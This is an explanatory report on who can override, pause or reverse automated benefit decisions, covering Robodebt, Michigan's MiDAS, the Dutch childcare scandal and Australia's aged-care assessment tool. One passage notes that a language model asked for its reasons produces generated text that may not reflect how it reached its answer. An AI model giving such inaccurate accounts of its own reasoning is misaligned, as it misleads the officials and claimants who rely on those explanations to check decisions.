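# Who can override, pause or reverse automated government decisions on payments and benefits

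## How an automated benefit decision is made, and where it can be stopped

Many governments use software to decide who receives a pension, an unemployment payment or a disability service, how much each person gets, and when the money stops. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or effectively determines, using written rules or a model learned from data. It is adverse if it refuses, cuts, suspends or cancels a payment or service, or raises a debt. Automation makes large benefit systems faster and more consistent, but it also spreads mistakes. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written by the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, lists among the risks "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period". The question of who can correct one result, halt the system or undo what it has already done became pressing after scandals such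 as Robodebt, in which the Australian government used a computer program to raise debts against benefit recipients.

Many of these systems are not AI in the narrow sense. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, covers systems ranging from programs that calculate a payment by a statutory formula to machine-learning tools that make predictions. The software does not always make the whole decision. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible uses in American unemployment insurance by their likely influence on the outcome. Text recognition is near the bottom, flagging claims as suspected fraud is near the top, and full adjudication with no human review is at the very top.

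### One claim, step by step

Noreen, an invented claimant, receives a fortnightly unemployment payment and earns $400 a fortnight in a bakery. Under her scheme, the first $150 of earnings doesn't affect her payment, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Her payment should therefore fall by $125, half of the $250 she earns above the threshold.

The process starts with data intake. Noreen types in her earnings and uploads a payslip, and a program converts the image to text. Errors at this stage are easy to fix because she or an officer can retype a figure or attach a document before her money is affected. Missing information is harder to spot. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that narrowly worded questions and fields can leave out information a decision needs without anyone realising.

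Software then matches Noreen's claim against other records, such as payroll data. The bakery trades under one name but is registered under another, so the program treats it as two employers and records her wages twice, as $800. An officer can call the bakery and delete the duplicate, but only if Noreen can dispute the data or the officer has a reason to check it.

The program then applies the rule correctly, but to the wrong figure. Half of $650 is $325, so Noreen loses $200 a fortnight more than she should. A caseworker normally cannot change this step, but the staff who are responsible for the policy and maintain the program can, and any change they make affects every claimant.

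At the decision step, the program may act alone, or an officer may enter a finding that the program uses to determine the outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that, under this Australian penalty system for job seekers, officers recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse and the computer then cancelled the payment. An officer who decides only the finding needs a separate power to change the outcome, and some systems don't provide one. In July 2026, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that assessors could not override the tool that classifies older Australians for aged-care funding.

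The agency then sends a notice. An officer can hold it back or correct it before it goes out, but once it is sent, time limits start to run. Under Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023), which governs benefit decisions, a posted notice counts as given when the mail would ordinarily arrive, unless someone proves otherwise. Noreen may never learn that a computer made the decision. According to iTnews, Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

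Noreen's next payment arrives $200 short. The program also recalculates ten earlier fortnights and raises a debt of $2,000. Staff can still suspend recovery of the debt, and in some cases they can keep paying the old rate while a review runs. Section 131 of the Act lets the head of the department continue the old rate only if the cut depended on a person's discretion or opinion, or would lead to a compliance penalty period. A cut that follows from arithmetic, like Noreen's, seems to fall outside this power, which is awkward because arithmetic is what agencies automate most readily.

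Review is the last step. It begins with internal review, in which a reviewer at the agency that made the decision looks at it afresh and must affirm it, vary it, or set it aside and substitute a new one. The department head can also start an internal review without an application. The next stage is merits review, in which an independent tribunal considers the case afresh and can normally substitute its own decision, though the person affected may have gone months without the money by then.

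### Override, pause and rollback

A case override is an official's power to replace the system's result for one person. Suppose an official reads Noreen's payslip, deletes the duplicate employer, restores the $200 and cancels the debt. This fixes Noreen's case but doesn't change the program, which will make the same mistake tonight about a waiter whose café also uses two names. Some statutes expressly grant this power. Section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, as published by AustLII, allows the responsible person to replace an incorrect computer decision on matters under the same part of the Act.

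A system pause is an order that stops a system, or one type of decision it makes, for everyone. For example, the agency head might order all earnings-based cuts to stop from tomorrow morning, so the waiter would keep his money. A pause only affects future decisions, so if no official had corrected Noreen's case, she would still be $200 short every fortnight. A pause also needs a fallback process for making decisions while the system is off, and a restart condition, which sets out what the agency must show before the system runs again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan for turning off the affected parts of a system and to have trained officers who can decide manually and explain the decision to the applicant.

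Rollback here means undoing decisions already made. If the duplicate-employer error took $200 a fortnight from 3,000 people for five fortnights, the agency owes them $3 million. It has to find those people, decide each case again, pay the arrears, cancel the debts and correct the files. Finding them depends on records of how the program reached each result. Software rollback, in which programmers return the program to an earlier version, may prevent new errors but doesn't repay anyone. An agency that starts repaying people while the faulty program is still running will have to repay some of them again for new errors.

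The law can complicate a rollback even when everyone agrees that the decisions were wrong. Under section 137 of the Act, if a person applies for review more than 13 weeks after notice of a cut, setting the cut aside does not by itself restore the earlier rate. The same applies when the department head reviews a cut unprompted and sets it aside after 13 weeks. An agency that discovers a fault a year late therefore needs another basis for restoring the old entitlement. Section 126 offers some help. If the wrong decision prevented an event from happening, the department head may treat the event as having happened where that is reasonable.

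### Whose decision it is

No official looked at Noreen's case before her payment fell, yet Australian law attributes the decision to a person. Under section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2015), the Secretary, the public servant who heads the department, may arrange for computer programs to be used, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision made by such a program is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The Ombudsman's 2025 report on the job-seeker penalties treats the section as still operating.

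Human caseworkers make these decisions as delegates, officials who use a decision power that the law gives to a minister or agency head. Section 234 of the Act permits the Secretary to delegate nearly all of these powers in writing, including to people who work for organisations that perform services for the government. The computer's output counts as the Secretary's own decision, not a delegate's.

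This could have prevented claimants from seeking internal review of a computer's decision, because they cannot seek it for decisions the Secretary makes personally. Section 129 appears to avoid this problem by including determinations that the Secretary "is taken" to have made. Noreen can therefore challenge the computer's result as she would a caseworker's.

Attribution makes the Secretary legally responsible for the decision, even if the Secretary has never seen Noreen's file or heard of the matching program. Control over the program implies a power to stop it, and a minister could presumably order a stop too, since the Secretary administers the law subject to ministerial direction. But section 6A contains no duty to monitor the program and no procedure for halting or restarting it. OPC now tells agencies that new laws authorising automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by position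 or title, with ultimate responsibility for the decision. This is usually the minister or someone senior, such as the Secretary or chief executive. The nominee resembles a responsible official, the named person or office holder who answers for a system and can order it stopped, but the nomination does not include the power to order a stop.

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 permits decisions "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This makes the officer responsible for running the computer, which is closer to being able to stop it.

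### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Noreen's formula is a fixed rule, so the same facts and the same version of the program always produce the same answer, and an official can identify the line that went wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends linking each rule to the section of the Act behind it and keeping old versions working, because an agency that makes a backdated decision may need the rule as it stood at the time. An agency that does both can carry out much of a rollback by computation, correcting the employer records, running the right version for each fortnight and paying the difference.

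A learned model works from statistical patterns in past cases. Suppose one gives Noreen a fraud score of 0.81, and the agency suspends anyone above 0.80. An official can override the suspension, but the score isn't based on a section of the statute, so the official has to go back to the evidence. If the agency retrains the model, the same file might score 0.74. Neither score establishes whether Noreen was entitled to her payment, so rerunning the model is not enough to correct past decisions. A person or a separate rule has to decide them again. Martin and colleagues note that models also lose accuracy as conditions change, and suggest that staff regularly check a random sample of outputs. When officials are deciding whether to pause a system, these checks may be their only early sign that something has gone wrong.

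Decisions that rely on a language model can be hard to reconstruct. These models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs on the same file can produce different summaries, and a supplier may change or withdraw the version an agency used. An agency that wants to be able to undo such decisions later has to store the instructions, documents and output at the time. Asking the model for its reasons is not a substitute, because its explanation is also generated text and may not match how it reached the answer. A language model can also influence a decision it does not formally make, for instance if an official reads only its summary of a medical report and the summary omits a crucial sentence.

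The type of question matters as well as the type of software. Overriding a formula's result corrects an error, because a formula has a right answer. Two careful officials may differ on whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work, so overriding that decision replaces one judgement with another. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion. Australian legislation may be becoming less cautious. iTnews reported that a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", a term that includes exercises of discretion. By late August the NDIS (2026) had announced that Parliament had passed new laws for the scheme.

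### Stopping cuts and stopping grants

When an agency pauses adverse decisions, people already receiving money keep receiving it. Some of them will no longer be entitled to it, so the public budget bears the cost at first, and they may have to repay the excess later if the agency reclaims it. New claimants receive nothing while they wait if the agency instead pauses a system that grants payments. If the software approves 5,000 claims a week and staff can manage 500 by hand, a four-week pause leaves 18,000 people in the queue.

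American unemployment insurance gives some idea of what such a queue looks like. Martin and colleagues report that states paid 97 percent of claims on time before the COVID-19 pandemic and fewer than 60 percent once applications surged. Those delays followed a surge in claims rather than a pause in automation, but a pause would also leave too few people to do the work by hand.

Some automated systems already have a manual process to fall back on if the automation is stopped. Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* sets out such a design for its winter heating payments. The computer makes an award if a person meets the criteria and otherwise makes no automatic award, while caseworkers handle manual applications. The manual process would still need enough staff to take on the automatic cases.

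Many programs both raise and cut payments. The one that cut Noreen's payment also raises payments when earnings fall, so switching it off would stop those increases along with the cuts. Anyone ordering a pause has to know which types of decision the software makes and be able to stop one type without the others.

There are four main views on who should hold these powers. One is that the staff handling a case should be able to override the result, because they may know things about the person that the software has no field for. Another is that results should stay uniform and reviewers should correct the errors, so that a person's income doesn't depend on which official handles their case. Some would give a named senior official the power to stop the system, because when a fault affects thousands of people, someone must be able to act for all of them at once. Others would give that power to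 courts and watchdogs, because an agency may be slow to halt a system it built and relies on.

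## Three failures that nobody stopped in time

People who argue about who should hold these powers often cite three scandals: Robodebt in Australia, the MiDAS unemployment system in Michigan, and the fraud controls on childcare benefit in the Netherlands. Robodebt ran on fixed rules, as MiDAS largely did. The Dutch benefits office used a learned model, but only to choose which claims to check. In all three cases, the people in charge received serious warnings while wrongful demands were still going out.

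### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings its benefit recipients declared with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details.

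The royal commission that later investigated the scheme describes what replaced this in its overview (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The department sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If a person didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average was high enough to reduce the benefit. The government planned 866,857 of these reviews for the first three tax years it examined and expected them to deliver most of a A$1.7 billion saving over five years.

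Suppose Tom earns A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. He spends the other 13 fortnights out of work and on benefit, truthfully reports no income for them, and owes nothing. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. Under the rule in Noreen's scheme, the first $150 of income doesn't affect the payment and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, so an income of A$1,000 cuts the payment by A$425. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that creates a false debt of A$5,525, which Robodebt's 10 percent penalty raises to A$6,077.50.

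Averaging also assigns Tom less than he earned in the fortnights he worked, but he wasn't claiming benefit then, so he gets nothing back. The method is only reliable for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Much like Tom, a student who finishes a course in November and starts work in January has half a year of benefit and half a year of wages in one Australian tax year.

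According to the department's own figures, by late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The program also had bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice, as happened to Noreen, because it failed to match employers' names. Programmers could have fixed these bugs without changing the averaging, which was part of the design.

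Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, asked its own lawyers about the idea in late 2014. They warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Social Security Act, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, a brief told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

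Deceit is part of the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately led Social Services officers to believe the scheme would not involve averaging. The anti-corruption commission classed this as serious corrupt conduct.

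The next warnings were public. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas the newspapers were full of stories about people with demonstrably false debts. The national council of welfare organisations wrote to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, explaining what was wrong with averaging. On 7 January 2017, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull sent Tudge a newspaper article making the same point. Tudge replied that the department did not simply take an average and apply it to all 26 fortnights.

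Doubts were growing inside the department that same week. Barry Jackson was running it while its secretary, Kathryn Campbell, was on leave. He asked what legal authority it had for averaging, because he had heard only that the department had always done it. Mark Gladman, one of its lawyers, found the arguments for averaging weak and suggested getting outside advice. On 11 January another lawyer, Glyn Fiveash, answered an unrelated query by explaining that "the annual amount cannot simply be divided by 26".

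Campbell could have stopped the scheme because the law placed the department's computers under the secretary's control. Ministers could also have stopped it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve recipients' experience of it, and resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that April. But the department used the pause to work on screens and letters, and restarted the system without an independent legal opinion on averaging.

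Karen Harfield, who managed the compliance division, had wanted something more thorough. She told the royal commission that in early January she suggested declaring a "major incident" and re-examining the scheme's assumptions. She said Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above her, angrily replied that the decision was Golightly's and that Harfield should do as she was told. Golightly died before either inquiry could question her. In an email on 21 January, Golightly told the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, that she wasn't sure they needed formal outside advice yet, and that she wanted to have something ready but "not scare the horses". Musolino replied that evening that they could consider getting a full legal review. Two days later, Musolino recommended one to another senior official, but then did not pursue it. She later said she would not have been brave enough to confront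 Golightly directly.

The two inquiries disagree about how senior the people at fault were. The royal commission found that Campbell had ordered staff to stop seeking legal advice so that the Ombudsman wouldn't discover the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found too little evidence for this, and thought Golightly's decision was the most likely reason the department never got outside advice. The royal commission also inferred that Campbell had noticed that the Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging, because someone so experienced was very unlikely to overlook it. The later inquiry pointed out that the even more senior head of Social Services had overlooked it too, and that nobody accused him of meaning to deceive.

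It accepted that Campbell was running a department of about 34,000 people, was handling 58 budget proposals, and assumed that Social Services had dealt with the law. It also accepted that Morrison, with 51 proposals, had relied on paperwork saying no legislation was needed. It cleared both of corrupt conduct, along with Musolino and one other official, but agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of serious maladministration. If its more generous account is right, it is in some ways more worrying for anyone designing these systems, because giving a senior person legal responsibility for a program did not ensure that the person knew the program was unlawful.

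The second finding of corrupt conduct was that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, which might have provided the missing check. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. Neither Wilson nor Withnell is likely to be prosecuted, because their key admissions to the anti-corruption inquiry cannot be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

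Ministers had also publicly committed themselves to the scheme. In December 2016 Tudge told television viewers who owed money, "We will find you, we will track you down", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The Goulburn Post reported that the royal commission accused Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism. It also said that Christian Porter, by then social services minister, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had. In August 2018, an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

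Court cases ended the scheme. In March 2019, government lawyers advised that the debt of a woman named Masterton had no statutory basis. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end her case without having to defend averaging in the Federal Court. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady.

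By then there was a second case. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how its client Deanna Amato came to owe A$2,754 after the department wrote to her old address, averaged her income when she didn't reply, and added a penalty. The government conceded her case in November 2019. In its order, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the court said that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed". Tribunal members had been setting aside individual debts on similar grounds for some time, but this ruling was public and addressed the method itself. On 19 November, shortly before the orders were formalised, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages, and it later agreed to refund or cancel those it had already raised this way.

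Much of the damage came after the faults had been widely reported. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751, or about four in five, afterwards. In total, the government raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023).

### MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan says it was designed to find fraud and to operate without human oversight.

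A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how this worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit against officials and the companies that helped build the system. The program looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, including in old claims. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant had stopped using. If claimants didn't answer within ten days, the program determined that they had committed fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

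According to the claimants, MiDAS made a mistake like the one in Tom's case by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and is then laid off. The program assigns her $500 in every week. She truthfully reports no earnings for the last eight weeks, so she appears to have hidden $4,000. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating the discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty. Fraud requires intent, and neither a payroll mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire establishes it.

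The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review of fraud cases, made public in December 2016, had found errors in 93 percent of those the computer had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed so far that year, from a different group of about 28,000. Staff appear to have played some part in the cases in this second group, so the 93 percent figure is the better measure of what the program did alone. Bridge Michigan puts the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000.

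Claimants and their lawyers were the first to see the pattern. In April 2015 a group of them and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court. Local television was also reporting on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. That autumn the agency said its employees would start double-checking the computer's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In April 2016 the state's auditor general reported that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them.

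The agency's leaders could have required staff to check fraud findings from the first day, since they eventually did so without any change in the law. The governor could have told them to, and the federal Department of Labor, which pays for states to run unemployment insurance, could have pressed them. The reasons nobody acted sooner are less clear than in Australia, because no public inquiry has gone through Michigan's emails in the same way. One plausible reason is that unanswered accusations looked correct. If most people never received the questionnaire or didn't understand it, few would appeal, and managers could take the low rate of appeals as a sign that the program was working.

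Revenue may also have been a factor, because fraud penalties went into a state fund. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, wanted a full audit of the fund and said that running a fully automated system of this kind had broken federal law. The agency's errors brought in revenue instead of causing a budget problem that might have drawn attention, though the fund's growth doesn't prove that anyone kept a faulty program going for the income.

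The agency stopped letting the computer make fraud findings on its own in August 2015, a few months after the lawsuit began. That was quick compared with Robodebt, but it did not help people who had already been accused. The 93 percent figure came out more than a year later, and Levin then demanded a review of every automated case from the period. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and later paid a settlement.

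### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim back much of the cost. The tax authority's benefits office pays them in advance and settles the account after the year ends, when parents may have to show what they paid. For years the office used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

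What parents owed depended on how officials and judges read the law, not on the score. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their whole share of the cost, the office treated them as entitled to nothing for the year. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the office advanced them €10,000, and they could document payments of €11,400. A proportionate rule would have cut the benefit by 5 percent, the undocumented share of the cost, and they would have repaid €500. The office would have demanded all €10,000. Parents could lose a year's benefit over a missing receipt or signature, and the law governing the benefit had no general hardship clause that would have let an official ask for less.

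In 2014 a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the office stopped the benefits of families who used it before examining their individual cases. These families are the best-known group of victims, but the risk model did not select them, so removing nationality from the model or switching it off would not have helped them. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of the families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017). He criticised the office for cutting them off abruptly, failing to tell them clearly what evidence it needed, and taking far too long over their objections.

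By August 2017 the office had a public report describing the problem. It had also had an internal memo since March, in which Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, said that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo only became public in 2020, during a parliamentary inquiry.

The head of the benefits office could have restored payments and stopped treating whole groups as suspects. The finance ministry was responsible for running the benefit and the social affairs ministry for the childcare law, so either could have sought a change to the law. Parliament could have passed one. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, could have interpreted the law less harshly.

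Each could blame someone else. Officials said the law left them no choice, and the Council of State's rulings supported them. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a 2013 scandal in which gangs claimed Dutch benefits for people from Bulgaria, so there was little reward for leniency. The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the courts. The legal excuse looks weak because the Council of State reversed its position in October 2019 and held that the office could set a proportionate amount, even though parliament had not changed the rule in the meantime.

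Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept attention on the affair until politicians could no longer ignore it. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020, and the whole government resigned in January 2021, while tens of thousands of parents were still waiting for compensation.

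### What failed

It is tempting to blame all this on algorithms, but the software played a different part in each case.

| Case | What the software did | What the law said | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compared records, averaged pay and raised debts | Entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income | Chose averaging, hid it from Cabinet and did not act on legal advice |
| MiDAS | Found discrepancies and issued fraud findings | Fraud required intent and carried heavy penalties | Let the findings take effect without a staff check |
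| Dutch childcare benefit | Ranked applications for checking | No general hardship clause, though judges later found room for proportion | Cut off whole groups and demanded full repayment |

Robodebt is the clearest example of an unlawful rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and contrary to the Act. Better code would not have fixed the problem, because the program was doing what its designers wanted. Case overrides would not have fixed it either, because they could have cancelled Tom's debt but nobody else's. The Dutch case is less clear-cut, because the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, so the system would have passed a test of whether it was lawful.

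All three systems also lacked an effective human check. Australia and Michigan took people out of most decisions. The Netherlands kept them in, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. Having a person do the work doesn't guarantee careful decisions either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cites a sample of Australian benefit records in which 714 calculations relied on apportionment, a method closely related to averaging. In 457 of them, the file already held enough evidence for a proper calculation. The debts in the sample date from 2003 to 2020, so some belong to the Robodebt years, and the sample can't show how often officers made this mistake by hand. But it casts doubt on whether the old process was reliably careful.

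There were many warnings, but they tended to reach people who could not or would not stop the system. Fiveash, for example, sent his advice to Musolino, the chief counsel, on 23 January 2017, within minutes of her asking colleagues for any advice they had on the scheme. She told the royal commission that she had arranged for her office to print the replies for another lawyer to analyse, and had not reviewed them as they came in. That lawyer said he did not recall any such arrangement. Fiveash's advice stated the law correctly, and Musolino received it nearly three years before the government gave up averaging. Much the same happened to Palmen's memo in the Netherlands. Because both documents were advice, a manager could leave them unanswered without having to give a reason.

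The agencies also placed the burden of proof on claimants, who were often the least able to meet it. Under Robodebt, the department asked for pay details from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online, according to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that most people wouldn't respond. It still counted silence against them, as Michigan did after ten days. Dutch parents who sent in documents faced a similar problem, because the office didn't tell them what was still missing.

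Finally, the agencies collected money before anyone had properly tested whether people owed it. Amato learned of her debt only when the government took her tax refund, and other Australians first heard of theirs from debt collectors. Michigan seized tax refunds and wages. The Dutch office refused normal payment plans to parents it had labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault, so some had to raise tens of thousands of euros while still contesting the claim. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian agency generally not recover a debt while a person disputes it. That would have let people dispute a wrong figure before they lost the money, although it would not have prevented the errors.

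## The view that staff handling the case should be able to override

The main argument for letting the staff handling a case override an automated decision is that the program uses only the facts collected on its form, while an official who visits or telephones someone usually learns others.

Suppose Marjorie, who is 86, applies for help at home. She can no longer cook or shower alone, but her daughter helps with both, so the form records that Marjorie has the support she needs. The daughter is moving to another city in three weeks. The assessor hears about this and types it into a notes box, which the program doesn't read. Marjorie gets a low level of funding that the assessor knows will be too low once the daughter leaves. The designers could add a question about carers who are about to leave, and they should if the problem is common, but they can't anticipate every circumstance that might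 matter.

Many benefit rules also require judgement about whether something was reasonable or whether a person's circumstances are special. Courts in Britain and Australia have long held that an official with discretion must consider the individual case and can't just apply a fixed policy. An official who must accept whatever the computer produces isn't exercising discretion. But this argument depends on the statute. If the law prescribes a formula, an official who departs from it is breaking the law, even if the result is sensible.

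An override can also be faster than an appeal. An official who spots a mistake before the agency notifies the claimant can correct it in minutes, and the claimant may never know. An appeal can take months, during which the person often has to manage without the money, and many people with a good case never appeal. Correcting the mistake early also saves the agency the work of reopening the file.

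Overrides can also show an agency that its program is faulty. If staff have to give a reason each time, and 40 of them give the same reason in a week, managers can see that the program is mishandling a type of case. Managers can still ignore a rising number of overrides, as they ignored lawyers' warnings in the Robodebt and Dutch childcare scandals, but they would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them.

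### How Australian assessors lost their override

Australians have been arguing about this power since late 2025 because of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which decides how much government-funded help older people get at home. The tool launched in July 2024, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026), and uses survey answers to set a person's funding and their priority in the queue. An assessor, typically a nurse or allied health worker, can spend up to three hours going through the questions with the older person. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding, according to HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025). It has done this for the Support at Home programme since the programme began on 1 November 2025, the day a new Aged Care Act took effect.

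The algorithm is rules-based, according to the national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Papers released under freedom of information law by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), which runs the tool, show that it works in three steps. It first assesses what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally any complications that set them apart from people with similar abilities and support. A second official, called an assessment delegate, makes the formal decision.

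In May 2025, the department's guide let assessors accept or adjust the result, and the software had an override button. By 1 November, the department had prohibited overrides for ongoing home support. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* cites page 51 of the May guide for the original permission and section 5.7.7 of the new assessment manual for the prohibition. When the publication asked why the guidance had changed, the department replied without giving a reason.

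The released papers suggest the change was rushed. A senior official circulated notes on overrides on 14 October 2025, and colleagues were still discussing example scenarios on 20 October. The department planned to publish the manual on 31 October, the day before the new system began, and prepared talking points for phoning assessment organisations that same day. According to the talking points, if an assessor wanted to recommend ongoing home support, the tool's result "must be accepted by the assessor". Assessors could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example. They could still override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The software would ask for a reason, and the department would monitor overrides and contact its contracted organisations about any that broke the guidance.

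One of the prepared questions begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asks how the department knows the algorithm will get the right result. The suggested answer is that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that the department will keep monitoring it. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who had reviewed the data from that trial, wrote that it was outside the scope of their review to examine whether the system worked well enough to take the funding decision away from people. They also thought it prudent to run a system of this kind for a time before letting it affect anyone's funding.

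The department made the change for legal reasons. Section 78 of the Act requires officials to classify people by criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department believes section 81-10 of the Rules allows only the level the algorithm produces. If that is right, an assessor who followed the May guidance after 1 November would have acted unlawfully, and the department could not restore the override just by rewriting its manual. But the government makes the Rules and can change them. The Rules were also incomplete. An official explained in an email of 19 October that they set out the first two steps of the algorithm but not the equations behind the third. Delegates therefore had to accept results that depended partly on equations outside the Rules.

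Officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, so the department was apparently still promising assessors an override a year after ministers decided to remove it.

At the same hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official at the department, said they checked that assessors had filled in the tool as their training required. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. She also said that the algorithm doesn't use what assessors type into the free-text boxes, although these notes help them write a support plan. An assessor could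 therefore mention in Marjorie's plan that her daughter had left, but this wouldn't affect Marjorie's funding.

A delegate who can't override an automated decision is still formally responsible for it. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from morally important choices by attributing them to an algorithm. This makes it hard to say who decided that a particular person should get less help than last year.

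Assessors who can't override the result still have some discretion. They can choose how to score a borderline answer, and one who thinks the algorithm is too harsh may score generously. Auditors would find that harder to detect than an override with a written reason. The department has since added a way to edit an assessment after seeing the result. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* contrasts this with lifting the ban on overrides.

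### The complaints and the requests for review

In November 2025, HelloCare reported that the aged care assessment tool had found no impairment in a woman with vascular dementia who needed round-the-clock care. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has given the government more than 150 examples of results it considers wrong, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding, and the examples don't show how common such results are. But if the dementia case was reported accurately, two careful assessors would not reasonably disagree about it.

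A mistake about priority can do as much harm as one about funding. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* reports that, as of 30 June 2026, everyone in the urgent category received funding within a month, while people in the medium category were waiting five to six months. If the tool assigns medium priority to someone who is deteriorating quickly, the assessor can't raise it.

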